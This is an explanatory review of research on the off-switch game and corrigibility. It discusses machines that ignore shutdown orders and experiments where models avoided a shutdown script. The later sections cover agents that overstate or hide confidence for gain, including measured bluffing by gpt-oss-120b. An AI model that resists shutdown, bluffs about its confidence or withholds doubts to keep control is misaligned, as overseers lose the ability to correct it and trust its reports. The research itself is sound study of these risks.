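*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a version of the game in which the machine can ignore a veto after asking for approval, which the original game doesn't allow. The off-switch game belongs to a wider framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine learns what a human wants from the human's behaviour.

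Carey's machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. The human recommends an action, and the machine decides whether to follow it. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error has made the machine value the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty machine values the risky action at 2 or more, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends.

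In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and the outcome is −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No other case can yield more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. A shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty machine expects more from carrying on than from stopping. It understands the order, but it assigns zero probability to its own values being wrong.

Hard-coding the machine to obey shutdown orders makes a positive average possible. For example, the human can earn 0.9 on average by always recommending the safe action and ordering a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one anyway. However, a faulty machine will bypass the point at which the human can give the order if it has a way to do so. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if they have made mistakes elsewhere in the system.

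Gleave, who wrote *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022) with Freedman, replies in a comment on that post that every method can fail if implemented wrongly. As far as Gleave knows, the game's creators never believed it would work under Carey's assumptions. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it gives a designer no way to find out which assumptions hold. Gleave also accepts the underlying concern. A machine that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream may treat a request for chocolate as a quirk of that person's psychology.

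In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli and colleagues examined the case against obedience. According to Carey, they found that a machine with the right beliefs about a human's preferences does no worse on average when it departs from the human's recommendations. To guard against wrong beliefs, they proposed that the machine follow orders for a trial period and then check how well its model predicted those orders. If the model did badly, the machine would defer to the human from then on.

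Carey describes a machine that would pass this test and still be dangerous. It can't tell a good action from a bad one, and it always performs the bad one when it means to do either. During the test, it watches the human choose the good action every time and concludes that its predictions are perfect. If the good action is shutting down, it will ignore every later order to shut down. The test misses the problem because it relies on the same faulty categories as the machine's decisions.

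Obedience alone isn't enough either. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give the example of a chatbot that gains from keeping people talking, which could obey every request to stop but manipulate users into never making one. They therefore add two conditions. The machine must make sure that the human requests a shutdown whenever carrying on would do more harm than good, and shutting it down must never leave the human worse off on average. They prove that an obedient machine that meets both conditions has a non-negative expected value for the human. But someone has to supervise the machine constantly, which they admit may be impractical.

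### A human who approves almost everything

The second theorem assumes normally distributed beliefs, and its main application is to a human whose mistakes are mostly small. Wängberg and colleagues allow any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. They treat a fallible human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences, and show that the machine's best move then depends on only five numbers. These are the probability that the action is good, its average benefit if good, its average harm if bad, and the human's chances of judging correctly when it is good and when it is bad.

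Acting beats asking when the benefits that the human would wrongly block outweigh the harm that the human would rightly stop:

Pr(good) · Pr(blocked if good) · benefit > Pr(bad) · Pr(blocked if bad) · harm

(The inequality in their corollary contains a slip. This version follows from the proof of their main theorem.)

As a rough illustration, suppose a human blocks 3% of good actions and 13.6% of bad ones, in line with Anthropic's figures for Claude Code's permission prompts. Asking this person is worthwhile only if the expected harm from bad actions is at least 22% of the expected benefit from good ones. An action with a 98% chance of a benefit of 1 and a 2% chance of a harm of 10 falls just short, at 20%. Asking a human who never errs about this action would raise its expected value by 0.20, but asking this person would lower it slightly, even if asking has no other downside.

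A well-calibrated machine might therefore be right to stop asking a supervisor who has stopped reading the questions.

### Asking again and again

Freedman and Gleave changed three assumptions of the original game, one at a time: that it lasts for one round, that the human is rational and that asking carries no penalty.

Suppose the game lasts for 100 rounds and the machine has two actions. It proposes one, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game, it would have nothing to gain by staying on. Here it can infer that the first action is bad, but it still has 99 rounds to try the second, so it stays on and proposes that one. Letting the human also answer "wait", meaning "not that action, but stay on", fixes this, because the machine can then infer from a shutdown order that neither action is good.

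Human error is harder to fix. If the human mistakenly orders a shutdown 10% of the time and the machine knows this, it may do better by ignoring some orders. Long, complicated plans are harder to judge than single steps, so the human will probably make more mistakes about them. Freedman and Gleave suggest having the human approve only small, simple actions, but then the human has to answer more questions as the task gets longer. They imagine a household robot that checks whether it should shut down before picking up each mug or touching a couch cushion.

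If those questions have any downside, the best machine will sometimes act without asking. Work on transfer of control began from this point, and Freedman and Gleave don't think acting without asking is necessarily bad. The disobedient machines in their examples mostly paused or chose something cautious, and were unlikely to take the action the human had rejected. Gleave would prefer a machine that asks only when it is uncertain, as long as its uncertainty is calibrated. Their reassurance therefore doesn't cover a machine like Carey's.

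### A machine that learns nothing from the answer

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two further reasons why a machine that is unsure of our preferences might not defer to us. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain that it will learn what we actually prefer.

The lack of interest in learning undermines the proof itself, because the proof works in the same way as the theorem about free information. A machine that didn't choose as that theorem requires would have no particular reason to wait. The doubt about what the machine will learn is closer to the problem of the fallible human, since an order to stop is useful only if it is a good sign that the action was bad.

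Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, cites Neth as a critic of this approach but is more optimistic about it. Thorstad argues that a shutdown request is credible evidence that carrying on could have terrible results. A machine that cares about results should therefore take the request seriously, and should want to shut down if the possible harm is large enough. On this view, anyone who disagrees has to explain why the machine would be badly confused about human preferences, or largely indifferent to them, even after people had stated them emphatically.

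Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues on how real models respond to shutdown requests. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that either explaining how to shut down or giving the reason for the request eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

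That fits Thorstad's view that these models were unsure what the user wanted and changed course when they found out. It also fits the more mundane explanation that the models were following whichever instruction was clearest. Newer models may behave differently, and the experiment didn't involve an action that could do serious harm.

### Learning preferences from data

The original game takes the machine's beliefs about the human as given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the machine learns them from a message containing a set of the human's choices, for example which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The machine uses these choices to estimate the human's preferences, and then acts, defers or does nothing.

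Benavoli and colleagues confirm the earlier results. With a rational human, deferring is always best for an uncertain machine and never worse than the alternatives for a certain one. With a fallible human, deferring is never best for a certain machine, and whether it is best for an uncertain machine depends on the specific numbers. But once communication has a cost, a certain machine never defers, even to a rational human. The paper also points out that these results don't require the certain machine to be correct.

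They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned preferences from 30 noisy choices, using four estimation methods. With the method that produced a single best estimate and no measure of uncertainty, the machine never deferred. The other three methods represented uncertainty with varying accuracy, but the machine's decisions differed only slightly between them. A rough measure of uncertainty was therefore much better than none. However, the simulated preferences came from the same family of functions that the machine assumed, so the simulations tested approximate calculation, not wrong assumptions like those in Carey's example.

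Benavoli and colleagues criticise Wängberg and colleagues for modelling a fallible human as someone who tries to minimise their own utility. That is an odd description of a person, but the human in the game has only two possible answers, so any mistake is also the worst available choice. Benavoli and colleagues also object that the machine in that version never learns anything about the human's preferences, and this criticism is harder to answer.

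A later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), deals with humans who can't compare two options. If the machine forces them to choose, they may pick one today and the other tomorrow, which makes them look irrational and gives the machine less reason to defer to them. The paper proposes letting people answer that the options are incomparable.

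They also propose giving a shutdown instruction strict priority, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh disobeying it. This would solve part of the problem, because the machine's estimate of the task's value would no longer affect whether it obeys. But the priority takes effect only once the human has given the instruction, so the machine still needs an estimate to decide when to ask the human.

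### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant, which is rarely true of someone supervising a coding agent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a human and a machine that each see only part of the situation. In this game, the machine should sometimes act without asking, even though the human is rational, asking carries no penalty and both still want the same thing.

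Their main example is an agent that helps a user delete some files. The user's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The agent has obtained code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the agent knows which. The payoffs from running the code are:

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
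|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails to delete anything on the newer one. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the agent always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the request. A user with version 1.0 refuses because approving would give −1 on average. A user with version 2.0 approves because that gives +2 on average. The average over all four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

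The best policy is to run legacy code without asking and to ask about modern code. Legacy code earns 3 or −1. Modern code earns 5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, where the user refuses it. The average is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4, compared with 1/2 for an agent that never asks.

The agent's advantage comes from knowing that legacy code can't do much damage. The user with version 1.0 doesn't know this and would refuse code that would have worked. Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, as in the original game, and that it never needs to ask if it knows everything the human knows. An agent that wrongly believed it had all the user's information would therefore think it could stop asking.

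### What a request tells the human

Under the best policy in the file-deletion game, the agent asks only when the code is modern, so a user who knows this policy can tell from a request that the agent has modern code. Garber and colleagues call this implicit communication. In this game the information doesn't change the user's answers, but in other games it can, and the agent may choose when to ask partly because of what the request will reveal.

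The inference works only if the user is right about the agent's policy. If the agent mistook modern code for legacy code, it would run the code without asking, and the code would crash for a user with version 1.0.

One improvement is to let the agent tell the user what it knows. In the file-deletion game, a single label, "legacy" or "modern", would let the user make every decision correctly and raise the average to 2. The agent could then always ask. But if the agent can share a little more than before and still not everything, it may ask less often.

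An invented example shows why. An agent has one of three scripts and its user has one of three computers, with all nine combinations equally likely. Again, only the agent knows the script and only the user knows the computer.

| User's computer | Script X | Script Y | Script Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −2 | +5 |
| 2 | +3 | +5 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −10 | −10 |

If the agent can't say which script it has, its best policy is always to ask. Users with computers 1 and 2 approve, users with computer 3 refuse, and the average payoff is 12/9, or 1.33. Running X without asking would lower it to 1.22.

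If the agent can attach one of two labels to its request, its best policy is to use one label for Y and the other for Z, so that users can approve each script exactly when it suits their computer. That leaves no label for X, and if X shared a label with Y, a user with computer 1 couldn't tell the useful script from the harmful one. The agent does better to run X without asking and accept the small loss on computer 3. The average rises to 1.67, but the agent now asks about only two of the three scripts. With a third label, it could go back to always asking, and the average would be 1.78.

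Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, adding a single message to the agent's vocabulary changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. Giving the human more information can also make the agent defer less. In a variant of the file-deletion game, the agent always asks when the user knows only the first digit of the version number, but when the user knows the full number, the agent does best by running one of the two kinds of code without asking.

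In each of these examples, the average payoff went up as the agent asked less often. People who want an agent to ask more often, perhaps because they don't entirely trust its judgement, can't assume that better communication will make it do so. Garber and colleagues say it is an open question how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

### One payoff for both

All these versions of the game assume that the machine tries to maximise the human's payoff, though it may be mistaken about what that is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with economists' models of employers and employees, whose interests differ from the start. In their game, the machine can go wrong only because nobody can specify in advance what it should do in every situation.

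Benavoli and colleagues proved that the human in their game has no reason to deceive the machine, at least when the human's mistakes aren't random. This result also depends on the shared payoff. Even with a shared payoff, the machine may have a reason to withhold information. Garber and colleagues considered a human who infers nothing from the fact that the machine has asked, and giving such a person more information can lower the payoff for both.

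They also warn that the payoff in a model may leave out things the human cares about. A machine that acts without asking could then maximise the wrong thing, even if its policy is the best one in the model.

The proof that waiting never leaves the machine worse off relies on the human vetoing only actions that are also bad for the machine. If the machine gained from acting even when U was negative, a veto in those cases would leave it worse off, and it could have a reason not to ask.

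## Agents that gain from sounding more or less sure

In the off-switch game, the human and the machine get the same payoff, so the machine benefits when the human rightly stops it. But an agent that earns a fee for each task loses the fee when its user takes a task back, even if the user is right to do so, and it may therefore report more confidence than it has.

The most obvious reason for an agent to overstate its confidence is to get more work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes systems in which agents bid for tasks by rating how well they expect to do them. It advises also weighing each agent's past success rate, because language models often overestimate themselves. An agent that overbid on purpose would win the same tasks as one that overestimated itself by mistake. An agent may also overstate its confidence to keep control of a job it has started. For example,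 a coding agent that expects its user to stop the job if it mentions a doubt can keep working by not mentioning it.

An agent can gain by understating its confidence when failures count against it and refusals don't. If its developers track only the success rate on tasks it accepts, it does best to accept only the easiest. Understating confidence can also prevent a failure that would have revealed a weakness, since nobody finds out how the agent would have done on a task that a human did instead.

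An agent can come to overstate or understate its confidence without anyone planning it. Suppose the people who rate a model's answers during training usually can't check them. If they prefer confident answers, training will strengthen whatever made the model sound confident, whether or not it was right. If they punish confident mistakes harshly and don't mind needless caution, training will push it toward sounding less sure. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, point out that nobody has to design an agent to seek revenue or engagement for this to happen. They cite earlier work in which training on human feedback led to manipulation, deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

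### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when it is free to send, commits nobody to anything, and can't be checked. A confidence report fits this description at the moment the user has to decide.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. Crawford and Sobel found that when the two want somewhat different things, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. The closer the sender's and receiver's preferences are, the more informative the messages can be. The theorem is right, but the published proof contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected.

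Suppose an agent's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The user chooses how much to rely on the agent, also from 0 to 100%, and wants her reliance to match its chance of success. The agent wants her reliance to be five points higher. Exact reports can't last, because the agent would add five points if she believed them and ten if she learned to subtract five.

If the agent wants five extra points of reliance, it can credibly send at most three vague messages: "below 13%", "between 13% and 47%" and "above 47%". The user answers each by choosing the middle of the range, which is about 7, 30 or 73. An agent whose true chance is 13% would like her to choose 18, which is as far from 7 as from 30, so it gains nothing by claiming the higher range. The highest message is the vaguest, covering more than half the scale. If the agent wants ten extra points, only two messages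 are credible, and if it wants 25 or more, the user should ignore its reported confidence.

These numbers describe a single exchange. An agent that expects to work for the same user again also has a reputation to consider.

### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues add reputation to the problem. Their game has two players, a user and an AI agent, and each round goes as follows:

1. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it, and so knows its exact chance of success.
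2. It reports either high or low confidence.
3. The user either delegates the task for a fee or does it herself, which takes more effort than the fee is worth but always succeeds.
4. If she delegated, she sees whether the agent succeeded. If she did the task herself, she learns nothing about how the agent would have done.

The agent earns the fee whether it succeeds or fails. It may be honest and always report the truth, or strategic and report whatever will earn it the most in fees over two rounds. It may also be more or less able, depending on how many of its tasks are easy. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, so she starts with a belief about each, updates both by Bayes' rule, and makes the best choice for the current round. Because the agent always knows its true chance of success, any false report comes from its incentives and not from poor calibration.

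Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to the user, doing it herself takes effort she counts as a loss of 6, and the fee is 2. Doing the task herself leaves her with 4. Delegating leaves her with 10p − 2 on average, where p is the agent's chance of success, so she should delegate when p is above 0.6. If the agent's chance is 0.9 on an easy task and 0.3 on a hard one, she would want to delegate the easy tasks and do the hard ones herself.

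If strategic agents always report high confidence, a high report comes from either an easy task or a bluff about a hard one. The cut-off of 0.6 is halfway between 0.9 and 0.3, so she should trust a high report if at least half of high reports come from easy tasks.

| Share of agents that are honest | Share of tasks that are easy | High report, task is easy | High report, agent is bluffing | Chance of success after a high report | User's choice |
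|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% of all tasks | 25% | 70% | delegates |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 45% | 62% | delegates |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 35% | 58% | refuses |
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 63% | 49% | refuses |

A user can therefore keep delegating to an able agent even if she thinks it is probably dishonest. In the second row, she does better by delegating even though nine in ten agents would bluff.

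### Why honest reporting doesn't last

In the final round, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect, so if the user delegates only after the agent reports high confidence, the agent will report high confidence.

The first round is less obvious, since a bluff might fail and cost the agent the next fee. But suppose that every agent reported honestly and the user knew it. She would then take a high report to mean an easy task. Easy tasks still fail one time in ten, so she would put any failure down to bad luck, not dishonesty. An agent with a hard task could therefore claim that it was easy and collect the fee without risking the next one.

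Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round, because a strategic agent would always do better by departing from it. The only exception they allow is that an agent might report honestly where its reports don't affect what it earns.

### What one failure does to a reputation

How much a strategic agent bluffs in the first round depends on whether the user would still trust it afterward. Arghal and colleagues divide the reputations that a user would initially trust into three regions. In the robust region, she still trusts the agent after a bluff fails. In the fragile region, she trusts it after a success but not after a failure. In the exposed region, she stops trusting it after any delegated task, even a successful one, because strategic agents send high reports more often than honest ones, so a high report makes the agent look more likely to be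 strategic.

A numerical example makes the regions easier to see. It uses the payoffs above and assumes, for simplicity, that the user knows 45% of the agent's tasks are easy, so she is unsure only about its honesty.

| User's belief that the agent is honest | Region | What a strategic agent does with a hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Below 18% | not trusted | its report makes no difference |
| 18% to 24% | exposed | always bluffs if this fee matters more to it than the next one, otherwise sometimes |
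| 24% to 68% | fragile | always bluffs if this fee matters more than 70% as much as the next one, otherwise sometimes |
| Above 68% | robust | always bluffs |

In the fragile region, a bluff has a 70% chance of failing. The agent collects this round's fee either way but loses the next one if the bluff fails, so bluffing every time benefits it only if it values this fee at more than 70% of the next.

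An agent that cares more about the next fee can't stop bluffing altogether, because a user who expected no bluffs would forgive every failure. It bluffs just often enough that a single failure leaves her undecided about trusting it again. It bluffs on 41% of its hard tasks if she starts out 50% sure that it is honest, and on 67% if she starts out 60% sure. Making the agent more patient doesn't lower these rates, but only makes her forgive failures more often.

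In this game, a good reputation does not keep agents honest. The agents with the best reputations bluff the most, because they can risk losing some of their reputation.

### When it pays to look unsure

A strategic agent with a hard task sometimes reports low confidence because it would lose the user's trust if it tried and failed. The report is accurate because the task is hard, so the risk of losing trust makes the agent more honest, to a limited extent.

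Under-reporting means giving a low report on an easy task. If the user delegates only after high reports, the agent never gains from this, because it gives up a fee it would probably have earned without harming its reputation. It can gain only if the user takes a low report to be at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one. Honest agents make this unlikely because they always report high on easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues prove that, whatever the fee, effort or reward, under-reporting can happen in equilibrium only if strategic agents outnumber honest ones. Even then, the agents that under-report also bluff about some of their hard tasks.

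An agent with different incentives might under-report its confidence more readily. Arghal and colleagues describe an earlier model, by Camara and Dupuis, in which an expert earns nothing from being hired and cares only about reputation. The expert leans toward advising against action because this reduces what the audience can learn about the expert. If developers score a language model on visible failures but not on needless refusals, its incentives would be closer to this expert's than to the fee-earning agent's.

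### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, as the agent. The first experiment had no real task. The prompt described the model as a strategic, high-ability agent with either an 85% or a 15% chance of success, and gave the payoffs, the user's current beliefs, and the weight of each round. The model then had to state its expected payoff from each report and choose a report. The researchers tried 100 combinations of beliefs and round weights and collected about 4,000 responses.

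The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail, and it did so at least half the time in 75 of the 100 combinations. It almost never understated its confidence, reporting high confidence on 98.3% of the tasks it would probably succeed at.

The model still bluffed less than the theory predicts, doing so in 71.6% of the cases where a perfect strategist always would have. When its estimated payoffs for the reports differed, it chose the report with the higher one 95% of the time, but the estimates were too pessimistic. In cases where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, it put the chance at 68% on average. Where its reputation would have survived any failure, it expected less than half of the next fee. A model that predicted its user's behavior more accurately might therefore bluff more.

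In the second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances. The researchers asked it multiple-choice mathematics questions, once plainly and once as part of the game, and compared 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked within the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.096 | 0.192 |
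| Average confidence when right, minus average when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share right when confidence was 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The overconfidence gap doubled, and by the measure in the fourth row, discrimination halved. Within the game, 56% of all reports were exactly 1.0.

However, only about a third of the increase in overconfidence came from higher reported confidence. The rest came from worse answers, and the researchers couldn't establish why the game made the model worse at mathematics. Accuracy still dropped when they shortened the prompt, lifted the limit on reply length or removed an instruction to reason about the user. The loss of discrimination is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on explaining that drop.

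### What the user loses

Arghal and colleagues estimated how much the bluffing harms a user by combining the model's reporting rates from the first experiment with calculated user choices. A user who believed every report lost 68% of the gains from delegation, meaning the amount by which an honest agent would leave her better off than no agent.

They split the loss into two parts. One is exploitation, which a user could avoid if she knew how often the agent bluffed and how likely she was to face each kind of agent. The remaining 71% comes from information that the reports no longer contain.

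In the earlier example, half the agents are honest and half the tasks are easy. The user would average 5.5 if every agent reported honestly, compared with 4 if she did every task herself. If strategic agents always bluff, she averages 4.75 and loses half that gain. Being more suspicious wouldn't recover any of it, because she is already right to delegate after a high report and can't tell which of those reports are bluffs.

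When 10% of agents are honest and 30% of tasks are easy, the gain from honest agents would be 0.9. A user who believes every report of high confidence gets about 3.0, which is worse than having no agent. A user who understands the bluffing refuses and gets 4, so she avoids being exploited but misses the 0.9 gain.

Users do better as strategic agents become more able, though not as well as with honest agents. When all the agents were strategic, a trusting user lost 562% of the gains if none were highly able and 36% if all were, and she broke even if 64% were. When more than 73% were highly able, she did better than a user who knew how the agent bluffed but misjudged how able it was, because that user turned away too many good agents.

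The 68% depends partly on the assumption that the model would always bluff in the second round, as the theory predicts. The researchers measured only its first-round reports. About two thirds of the trusting user's loss comes from the second round, and they describe this part as largely mechanical. They also applied the high-ability agent's reporting rates to low-ability agents, although a low-ability agent bluffed 11 points less often in a separate check.

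### How far one model and two rounds carry

The experiments show that gpt-oss-120b can distort its confidence for gain when its instructions give it a reason to. The prompt told it to maximise its payoff, called it strategic and explained that a strategic agent's report need not be true. A model that follows instructions well would bluff under that prompt. The experiments don't address whether deployed agents have a similar payoff, but a company could supply one in system instructions that the user never sees.

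The wording of the prompt strongly affected the bluffing rate, which was 56% in the headline result and 62% to 86% under the other versions with a reported rate. The trusting user's loss reached 85% under the worst version. The bluffing itself seems robust, but its exact rate depends as much on the prompt as on the model.

Other models may behave differently. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) put several language models in a simulated job market, where gpt-oss-120b won the largest share of the work by underbidding aggressively. Gemini 2.5 spent more of its time training to build a reputation. This suggests that gpt-oss-120b may compete unusually hard for work, so a result from it alone could overstate how much a typical model would bluff. However, stronger models could be better at predicting when a bluff is safe.

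Arghal and colleagues defend the two-round game by arguing that the second round can represent the whole future, since the agent always weighs the present fee against its later reputation. That is reasonable for the agent, but the user is modeled less realistically. In the game, she never delegates a task just to find out how good the agent is, although someone who expected to use it for a year might well do so. She also always learns whether a delegated task succeeded, whereas in practice a bug in delegated code may stay hidden for months.

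Users may pay little attention to an agent's stated confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. An explanation that pointed to specific evidence in the question mattered more. An agent gains little by misstating its confidence to a user who ignores it, but it might distort its explanations instead. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people under-responded to AI predictions but made less effort when the AI was confident. An agent that overstates its confidence could therefore face less scrutiny even if it gains little trust.

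### The question the agent doesn't ask

The Confidence Game has a human-side gate, so the agent has to make a false report to get the outcome it wants, whereas with an agent-side gate it would only have to stay silent.

In the earlier example, each question carries a loss of 1 and each mistake a loss of 4, so the agent should ask when its chance of being right is below 0.75. Suppose its estimates are perfect and it cares about the user's losses, but it also gains 0.6 from making a decision itself. It will then act alone whenever its chance of being right is above 0.60. This is how an agent that is 15 points overconfident behaves, and it raises the user's average loss from 0.75 to 0.84. Better calibration would not reduce that loss, because the agent's estimates are already perfect.

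An agent that tries to avoid blame errs in the other direction and asks too often, though each question looks reasonable on its own. If a mistake is twice as bad for the agent as for the user, the agent asks whenever its chance of being right is below 0.875, and the average loss is 0.81.

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) describes cheap talk as one of two main approaches to strategic communication. The other covers agents who can withhold information but can't lie, which is closer to the agent-side gate. In models of that kind, the receiver can treat an incomplete disclosure as a sign that the sender is hiding something. A suspicious user of a coding agent can't infer this from the agent's silence, because silence is normal and most of the steps the agent takes without asking are harmless. Training the agent never to make false statements wouldn't help either, since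 an agent that stays silent hasn't made one.

An agent-side gate also changes which outcomes the user can see. In the Confidence Game, she learns whether the agent could do a task only if she delegates it. Under the gate, the decisions the agent keeps produce outcomes, but when it escalates, no one sees what it would have done. An agent that keeps decisions to stay in control therefore leaves evidence of its mistakes, if someone notices them, while one that escalates to avoid blame leaves a record of few decisions and no mistakes.

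### Overstating confidence to help people

People often misuse confidence figures, and a designer who knows how could distort the figures to correct for the misuse rather than to benefit the agent.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether distorting an AI's stated confidence could make people's final answers more accurate. They used four kinds of question: which period a painting came from, which city a photo showed, whether a comment was sarcastic, and how much a person earned. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice with its confidence, and could then change their answer. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated. The researchers used thousands of these exchanges to model how people use advice. According to this model, people's final answers would be most accurate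 if the AI overstated its confidence.

The study tested the distorted advice on about 50 new participants for each kind of question. According to Stanford HAI's account (2022), a confidence of 70% might become 80%, and accuracy rose by 2 to 6 percentage points compared with undistorted advice. People had tended to ignore advice given with 60% to 70% confidence, even when it was better than their own judgement. A further test with British participants also found an improvement.

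The conditions favoured overconfidence. The advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, while people working alone were right 64% to 73% of the time, so almost anything that made participants follow the advice more would have helped. The gains were larger on the two kinds of question where the advice was most accurate. Participants also got no feedback on individual questions, so they couldn't discover that the figures were inflated. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead people, and they don't recommend the method for practical use.

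Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, got the opposite result. Their AI identified cities from photos with 70% accuracy, and its stated confidence averaged 60% (underconfident), 70% (calibrated) or 80% (overconfident). Calibrated advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points, overconfident advice by 7.2 and underconfident advice by 6.5. People followed 41% of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, compared with 28% of the calibrated AI's. The two studies may well have differed because of how much better the AI was than the people using it.

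Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the problem and gave them feedback on each answer, and 74% recognised it. But they lost trust in the AI's predictions, rejected good advice, and did no better overall.

People can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people use only an AI's stated confidence to judge whether it was right. Each person made 50 judgements and learned the answer after every one. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten judgements to 87% in the last ten. Well-meant exaggeration is therefore a temporary fix, because regular users who see the results will learn to discount it. A designer who responded by exaggerating further would repeat the cycle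 of exaggeration and discounting that rules out exact reports in the cheap-talk model.

The AI in that experiment was easier to correct for than a bluffing agent. It overstated its confidence but still mostly gave right answers higher figures than wrong ones, so people only had to move their cut-off for trusting it. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant a probable mistake, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. If an agent reports the same high confidence on easy and hard tasks, no cut-off can separate them.

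Distorted confidence figures can also change how sure people are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that some people's confidence in their own answers moved toward the AI's stated confidence, whether theirs started higher or lower. Someone who works with an AI that overstates its confidence may become too sure of their own judgement, which they need to catch the AI's mistakes.

Designers can treat uncertainty as a strategic signal without distorting it. In *Uncertainty Is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should consider how displays of uncertainty shape people's habits over repeated use. In their pilot study, 180 people could accept an AI's recommendation or pay to verify it. Feedback on each item and a scoring rule that rewarded participants'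 own judgements made them verify more often and roughly halved their blind acceptance of wrong recommendations. The researchers did not change how the AI reported its uncertainty.

Exaggerating confidence can also help only if there is a hesitant person to persuade. Vodrahalli and colleagues limit their suggestion to AI that gives advice, and say that calibrated uncertainty remains valuable for systems that act largely on their own. With an agent-side gate, raising the agent's confidence makes it ask less often without persuading anyone.

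## Scoring confidence reports so that honesty pays

In the Confidence Game, the agent earned the same fee whether or not its confidence report was accurate. A user who eventually learns whether the agent was right can change this with a scoring rule, a formula that rewards or penalises the reported number once the outcome is known. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the standard definition. A scoring rule is proper if an expert who cares only about the score can't expect to do better by misreporting their belief, and strictly proper if they should expect to do worse.

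### The quadratic rule

Glenn Brier proposed the best-known scoring rule in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. Let r be the reported probability, and let o be 1 if the agent turns out to be right and 0 if it turns out to be wrong. The agent pays a penalty of k(r − o)², where k sets how heavy the penalties are. If the agent believes its chance of being right is p, it expects to pay

k[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = k(r − p)² + kp(1 − p)

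The agent's report doesn't affect the last term, so the agent minimizes its expected penalty by reporting r = p, which makes k(r − p)² zero. If k is 100 and the agent believes it has a 70% chance, its expected penalty is 21 if it reports 70%, 22 if it reports 80% and 25 if it reports 90%.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were just the distance between the report and the outcome, the same agent's expected penalty would be 42 for an honest report and 30 for claiming to be certain, so it would always claim to be certain.

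The other common choice is the logarithmic rule, which scores a right answer ln r and a wrong one ln(1 − r). The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the reported confidence r approaches 1.

Neither rule makes the agent's belief correct. An agent that believes it has a 90% chance of success will report 90% even if its true chance is 70%.

### When the report decides who acts

The scored report can also determine whether the user lets the agent act. In this setup, she lets it act if it reports at least 0.75, and the agent gains B from being allowed to act. We assume for now that she finds out whether the agent's answer was right even when she doesn't let it act.

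An agent whose true confidence is below 0.75 can report exactly 0.75. It gains B and expects to pay an extra k(0.75 − p)², so overstating pays whenever

0.75 − p < √(B/k)

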